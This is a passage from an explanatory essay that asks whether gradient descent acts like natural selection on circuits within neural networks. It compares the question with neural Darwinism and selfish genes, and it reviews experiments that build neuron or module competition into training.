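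Of all the evidence, this comes closest to supporting the five-step argument. A resource is scarce, an early advantage sustains itself, and the agent as a whole gets less reward than it could. But the trap doesn't require any circuit to have aims of its own. It arises because the agent's choices determine what data it collects. At every stage, the representation is the best possible one for that data, so each weight behaves as expected under the objection from gradient descent.

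Changing the data can therefore help even if the network stays the same size. In a longer version of the task, agents normally started every attempt at the first of four stages and often failed to reach the later ones. Letting them start at any stage for a while improved their final return in all 20 paired comparisons. The returns also improved when Shi, Han and colleagues froze the part of the network that stores the features, so overlapping features were not the only obstacle. They also obtained gains on some public benchmarks, but those tests don't establish that superposition was the cause.

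### What it would take to copy a circuit

Biologists usually mean more by natural selection than unequal growth. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, describes the usual core requirement as a combination of variation, heredity and differences in fitness. *Breeding novel solutions in the brain* adopts John Maynard Smith's list of multiplication, inheritance and variability. Circuits in a trained network vary and can grow, but it isn't clear that they multiply or have offspring.

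Neuroscientists have had the same dispute about the brain. In neural Darwinism, a theory associated with Gerald Edelman, groups of neurons compete for stimulation and reward, and the successful groups become stronger. Fernando, Karishma and Szathmáry (2008), in *Copying and Evolution of Neuronal Topology*, argue that these groups are not units of selection because they never replicate. They call the groups a population of hill-climbers, each of which improves by changing itself. *Neuronal boost to evolutionary dynamics* makes the related point that keeping a useful circuit stable is different from copying it.

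*Breeding novel solutions in the brain* describes the original theory of neural Darwinism as a single round of variation and selection, whereas evolution repeats the cycle. *Novelty and imitation within the brain* places the theory halfway between hill-climbing and a full evolutionary search. Training on modular addition resembles the single round, since it keeps a few of the original circles and produces no new ones from them.

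Copying a circuit would require several mechanisms. In the model of Fernando and colleagues, each neuron in one layer first needs a partner in a second layer. The second layer then has to reconstruct the first layer's connections from the timing of the first layer's activity. A learning rule strengthens a connection when one neuron fires just before another. This rule copied a pattern along a chain of 50 neurons without error, but it failed on some circuits of only three neurons. For example, if one neuron activated a second and the second activated a third, the copy could acquire a false direct connection from the first to the third. Reliable copying needed further mechanisms to correct such errors.

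Copying has the benefit that a bad variation spoils only the copy. Gradient descent instead changes the only version of a circuit. It has no step that copies one circuit's weights to another part of the network. Similar error signals can produce two similar circuits, but neither is then the parent of the other. *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* points out that we must know which individual is whose parent to talk about heritability and fitness. When a developer copies a trained model, all its circuits are copied together, so none becomes more common relative to the others.

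Circuits do have inheritance in a weaker sense, because a circuit after one training step closely resembles the same circuit before it. Fernando and colleagues note that neuronal groups show this correlation between earlier and later states without multiplying. This correlation is enough for an advantage to build up, as in the example with two circuits, but it doesn't produce a growing population of descendants that can vary independently.

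A circuit may also not be a single thing on which selection could act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* distinguishes replicators, which are copied, from interactors, which interact with their environment as cohesive wholes and so affect which replicators are copied. An organism is a typical interactor, since all the genes in it are lost together when it dies. Gradient descent updates each weight according to its own gradient, so one part of a circuit can grow while another shrinks. Most of the connections of the quote-closing circuit's main components had nothing to do with closing those strings, so the circuit's boundary also depends on which task a researcher is studying.

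### A separate interest

Even full natural selection favours parts that harm the whole only if those parts can spread without depending on the whole's success, as genes occasionally can. A gene variant on one of a pair of chromosomes normally reaches half of an animal's offspring. In mice, a group of linked genes called the t haplotype reaches more than half, because it damages sperm that don't carry it.

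Suppose carriers of such a variant have 20% fewer offspring than other animals but pass it to 90% of the offspring they do have. For every offspring that an ordinary animal would have, a carrier then passes on 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 copies of the variant, compared with 0.5 copies of an ordinary gene. The variant spreads even though it makes its carriers less fertile, so it makes sense to say that the gene has an interest separate from the animal's.

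The equivalent for a circuit would be a way to grow that didn't depend on lowering the loss. The two-circuit example has no such mechanism, since each circuit grows at a rate proportional to how much it reduces the error. The competition for capacity described in earlier sections doesn't provide one either, because a shortage of dimensions makes the network drop its least useful features rather than favour parts that harm it.

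The five-step argument therefore supports the conclusion that training can sort circuits if their growth differs persistently in ways that depend on the circuits themselves, whether or not they compete for a resource. That training favours self-serving circuits is a much stronger conclusion, and it also requires a circuit's growth to depend on something other than its contribution to the loss. Reinforcement learning is the most plausible place to look for this, because a circuit that influences behaviour also influences which data the network learns from. The two-branch experiments show that this feedback can preserve a worse policy, but they don't show that it favours a circuit because of what the circuit gains.

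### Competition by design

Researchers can also build selection or competition into training. In *Pruning as Evolution*, Shah and Khan (2026) treated each of the 768 hidden neurons in a small digit classifier as a population. They multiplied each neuron's weights by a "mass" that started at 1. Gradient descent trained the weights, and a separate replicator rule raised the masses of neurons with above-average fitness and lowered the rest.

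The replicator equation keeps the total mass fixed, so a neuron can gain mass only if others lose it. A neuron's fitness was the size of the loss's slope with respect to its mass, minus a small penalty. This ignores the slope's sign, so a neuron that raised the loss could be as fit as one that lowered it. Shah and Khan report a single run for each version of the rule, and no neuron's mass fell below 0.6, so none came close to dying out. Removing the 35% of neurons with the least mass reduced accuracy from about 98% to 95.5%, and removing half reduced it to about 88%. The rule ranked the neurons, but the researchers had added it themselves, so the result is not evidence that gradient descent alone works this way.

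Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) introduced a stronger form of competition in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*. They divided a layer of an image classifier into modules, usually four. For each image, only the module with the strongest activation stays on, and only that module learns from the classification error. An added loss term pushes the network toward a decisive choice of one module for each image.

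On its own, this arrangement can collapse because the modules compete for training examples. A module that responds slightly more strongly receives more images, learns more from them and responds more strongly still. If one of four modules took every image, the layer would use only a quarter of its capacity. Rossigneux and Haroun therefore added another term that pushes the network to use all the modules about equally.

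In another version, the modules also compete for neurons. Their widths can change during training but share a fixed total, so one module can widen only if others narrow. Accuracy was almost the same as with fixed widths, but the choice of module became more informative about what an image showed. With four modules, the information rose from 0.41 to 0.64 nats, out of a maximum of 1.39. In an ordinary network, the identity of the most active of four equivalent groups of neurons carried only about 0.04 nats.

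The modules came to specialise in broad categories such as dogs or vehicles, although the terms that created the competition did not use labels. Accuracy on 100 classes of image was 57.8%, compared with 58.8% for the ordinary network. To test whether the specialisation mattered, Rossigneux and Haroun removed one module at a time and compared how much accuracy fell for the classes that mainly used it and for the others. In one layer, accuracy fell by 11.0 percentage points more for the module's own classes than for the others, but the same test on an ordinary network gave a gap of 10.6 points. In the next layer, the gap was 18.2 points with competition and 6.8 in the ordinary network, so the competition had a clear effect there.

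Competition in this network follows rules set by its designers, including one active module per image, a fixed total width and a term that prevents any one module from taking over. An ordinary dense layer has no such rules. Even with these rules, the modules don't copy themselves, and gradient descent trains them all on one combined loss.
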